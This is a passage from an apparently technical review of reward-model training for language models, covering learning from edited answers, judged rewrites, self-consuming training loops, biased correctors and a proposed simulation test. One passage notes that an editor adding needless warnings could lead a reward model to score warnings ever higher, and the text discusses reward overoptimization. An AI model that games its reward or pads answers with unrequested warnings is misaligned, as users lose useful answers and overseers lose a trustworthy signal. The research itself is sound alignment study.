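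Wang and colleagues also trained policies to imitate the edited answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score on Arena-Hard rose from 18.3 to 55.5, but the answers came from a system of 70-billion-parameter models that also selected the best of several edits. Without a policy trained on judged pairs from the same models for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from editing.

Edits can stand in for ordinary preferences only under certain conditions. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, set these out for people who edit a model's answers for their own use. Let q(y′|y) be the probability that an editor turns answer y into y′, and let π* be the ideal KL-penalized policy. They assume that

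q(y′|y) / q(y|y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y).

Pairs of answers and edits follow the Bradley-Terry model if the editor's changes match the ideal policy's probabilities. For example, if the ideal policy is four times as likely to write y′ as y, the editor must turn y into y′ four times as often as it turns y′ into y. An editor that adds needless warnings and never removes them violates this assumption, because its ratio of additions to removals has a zero denominator. A reward model trained on its pairs could keep lowering its loss by scoring warnings higher and higher.

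Misra and colleagues also assume that the editor has some chance of producing the best answer from any starting point. In their experiments with simulated users, combining several ways of learning from edits worked better than relying on one. They trained policies to reduce the amount of editing and did not measure a reward model's accuracy on new answers.

### Does it help to judge the rewrites?

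Aligner's loop accepts every rewrite as an improvement. In RMBoost, skipping the check on rewrites lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.2 on another, and left it unchanged on the third. PaLM 2-L was a strong model for its time and rewrote each answer only once, which probably kept the number of bad labels low.

Judging matters more as an answer is rewritten more times. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite an answer and stop when it preferred the previous version. After one or two rewrites, GPT-4 had no clear preference between this method and rewriting without a judge. With more rewrites, it preferred the judged version up to 72.5% of the time. The fifth rewrite beat the second in 81% of comparisons with a judge, but in only 33% without one.

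The judge became less reliable as the answers improved. It agreed with its first choice every time at the start of a chain, about 80% of the time after four rewrites, and about half the time when deciding whether to stop, which is no better than chance. Random errors in both directions are still less harmful than Aligner's one-sided labels.

Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned policies on only the final answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 79.3% after training on the original answers. They didn't train a reward model on the chains or compare the chains with on-policy judged pairs.

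Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested a related use of comparisons. A labeler chose between an existing training answer and a new one by the model, and the new answer replaced the old one if it won. They then retrained the model from scratch to imitate the updated set of answers. With small language models in place of fallible labelers, this worked better than DPO in all four settings tested, though DPO worked well when the comparisons were accurate. Replacing answers without comparing them first made the model worse. The experiment used new answers rather than rewrites, but it suggests that human comparisons may be more useful for checking model-written answers than for training a model on the contrast between answers, at least when the labels are unreliable.

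Several projects guard against bad or one-sided corrections. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for making training data, has a judge score each rewrite again before accepting it. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, balances 405 corrections from "supported" to "unsupported" with 389 in the other direction, so the model can't satisfy them all by always giving the same verdict. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses both improved and worsened versions of tutors' replies. For code, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses pairs of correct and deliberately broken programs, without comments that would reveal the errors.

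### Correction in repeated training

Models that train repeatedly on their own output can get steadily worse. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, prove that correcting the output first can make this process more stable. In their theory, correction turns the model's distribution p into

(p + γp*) / (1 + γ),

where p* is the best distribution this type of model can represent and γ is the strength of the correction. Each round trains on real data plus λ times as much corrected data. If p* matches the real distribution exactly, the effect of the initial error shrinks in each round by a factor of

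λ / ((1 − λ)(1 + γ)).

With λ at 0.4, each round multiplies what remains of the initial error by 0.67 without correction and by 0.33 with γ at 1. After five rounds, 13% of the initial error remains without correction and 0.4% with it. A separate error from limited data and imperfect training doesn't disappear.

The proof also requires the model to start close to the optimum and λ to be fairly small. Its strongest assumption is that the corrector pulls the output toward the right answer, which is hard to satisfy when nobody can write down what people prefer. Gillman and colleagues tested the idea where outside knowledge was available. In their main experiment, a physics simulator corrected errors in computer-generated human movements, such as a foot going through the floor. Over 50 rounds, the corrected loop avoided the collapse that occurred without correction, even with as much synthetic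 data as real data. They didn't test language models.

The formula extends to a biased corrector if we replace p* with the distribution the corrector favours, c, and assume the model can fit its training data perfectly. Without real data, the model gets closer to c in every round, but with real data it settles on a mixture in which the share of c is s/(1 + s), where s = λγ/(1 + γ). If λ and γ are both 1, that share is a third. Stronger correction raises it towards a half, so strengthening a biased corrector makes the final result worse.

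A biased verifier has a similar effect. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a verifier that accepts or rejects a model's output before the next round of training. They prove that, in a linear regression model, filtering can help at first, but repeated training eventually moves the estimate to the center of the verifier's assumptions. A stricter verifier changes only how fast the estimate gets there. In experiments with image generation and a small language model, early gains could also level off or reverse.

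Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, connect this kind of selection to RLHF. If a reward model selects from a very large number of outputs in each round, t rounds of retraining on the selected outputs give the same policy as RLHF with a KL coefficient of 1/t. In the earlier example where 1% of answers had scores that were too high, ten rounds would raise their share to 36%, the same as RLHF with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution limits the drift.

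These theories describe models that imitate their training data, not reward models. Still, they give a good reason to keep collecting human preferences, because a corrector or an automatic judge can pass on its biases no matter how many new pairs it produces.

### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | New human labels | Extra models to run | Shift addressed | Strongest kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
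| Fresh labels | Every round | None | Response shift, and prompt shift if the labels cover new prompts | Human judges compared policies trained on equal amounts of old and mixed data |
| Reweighting old comparisons | None | None, but the reward model needs retraining | Response shift, where the old data still has relevant answers | Policy win rates, with most of the gain due to a different KL penalty |
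| Better reward models | Usually none | Usually none, though some methods need a rewriting model or a large judge | Both | Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets and policy training with a gold model |
| Ensembles and constraints | None | Several reward models for an ensemble, none for a KL penalty | Mainly response shift | Best-of-n and PPO with a gold model |
| Prompt restriction | None | None | Prompt shift | Results from one large training project |
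| Corrected pairs | Every round in Aligner's loop, none if an existing model does the rewriting | A corrector, and preferably a judge | Response shift | Policy benchmarks against judged pairs, and reward model accuracy on fixed datasets |

Corrected pairs save human labor only if the corrector can be used for several rounds without new labels. A corrector can also work on a single answer to an open-ended request, whereas Reward Learning on Policy needs several answers to agree.

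### A proposed test

A simulation could fairly compare corrected pairs with fresh labels and show why any gain occurs. Nobody has run the design proposed below.

All versions would start with the same policy, prompts and preference data. One gold reward model, from a different model family, would replace human labelers and supply every label, as well as the final scores. Each version would receive 1,000 new labels in the first round, then 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 in the next three. The amounts grow because *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that gains from repeated training on selected synthetic data level off too early when every round uses the same amount.

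| Version | Use of the new labels | New pairs for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | Compare answers by the reference policy | The compared answers |
| Fresh answers | Compare answers by the current policy | The compared answers |
| Unjudged rewrites | Train the corrector | Current answers and their rewrites, with the rewrite always winning |
| Judged rewrites | Half train the corrector, half judge its rewrites | Current answers and their rewrites, with either able to win |
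| Rewrites of old answers | Train the corrector | The reference policy's answers and their rewrites, with the rewrite always winning |

The corrector would learn to turn the losing answer in each comparison into the winning one. Every version should use the same total compute, including any used to train and run the corrector. Versions without a corrector could use the compute this frees up for a larger reward model, since larger ones have been less prone to overoptimization.

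Each round needs two main measurements. The first is the reward model's ranking accuracy on pairs of new answers from the current policy, before and after policy training. The second is the gold reward at fixed KL divergences from the original reference policy, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 nats. If versions were compared at different KL divergences, one could look safer simply because its policy had moved less. A third measurement, which takes less work, is accuracy on held-out pairs of answers and rewrites, which would help reveal a shortcut.

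Each version needs several runs. If runs vary as much as PPO did in the importance-weighting experiments (a standard deviation of 2.7 points), five runs per version would give the difference between two versions a standard error of 1.7 points. That would be enough to detect a gap of 4 or 5 points, but not one of 1 or 2.

Different results would support different explanations of the corrector's gains:

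| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Up-to-date answers prevent collapse | Fresh answers and rewrites of current answers keep ranking accuracy high, while old answers and their rewrites don't |
| Close comparisons teach the reward model more | Judged rewrites give higher ranking accuracy and gold reward than fresh answers do |
| The corrector simply supplies better text | Gold reward rises without better ranking accuracy, and a policy that only imitates the rewrites does equally well |
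| Apparent gains in reward model accuracy come from the corrector's style | Accuracy is nearly perfect on held-out rewrites but close to 50% on pairs of policy answers |

If judged rewrites did better than unjudged ones, the likely reason would be bad labels on the unjudged rewrites, but the gap could also arise because the two versions train their correctors on different numbers of labels. Gold labels are easy to get in a simulation, so an extra run could keep the unjudged version's corrector and have the gold model relabel all its rewrites. Any improvement over the unjudged version would then come from the labels alone. Human raters should also compare a sample of the final policies' answers, because the gold model might favour the corrector's style.
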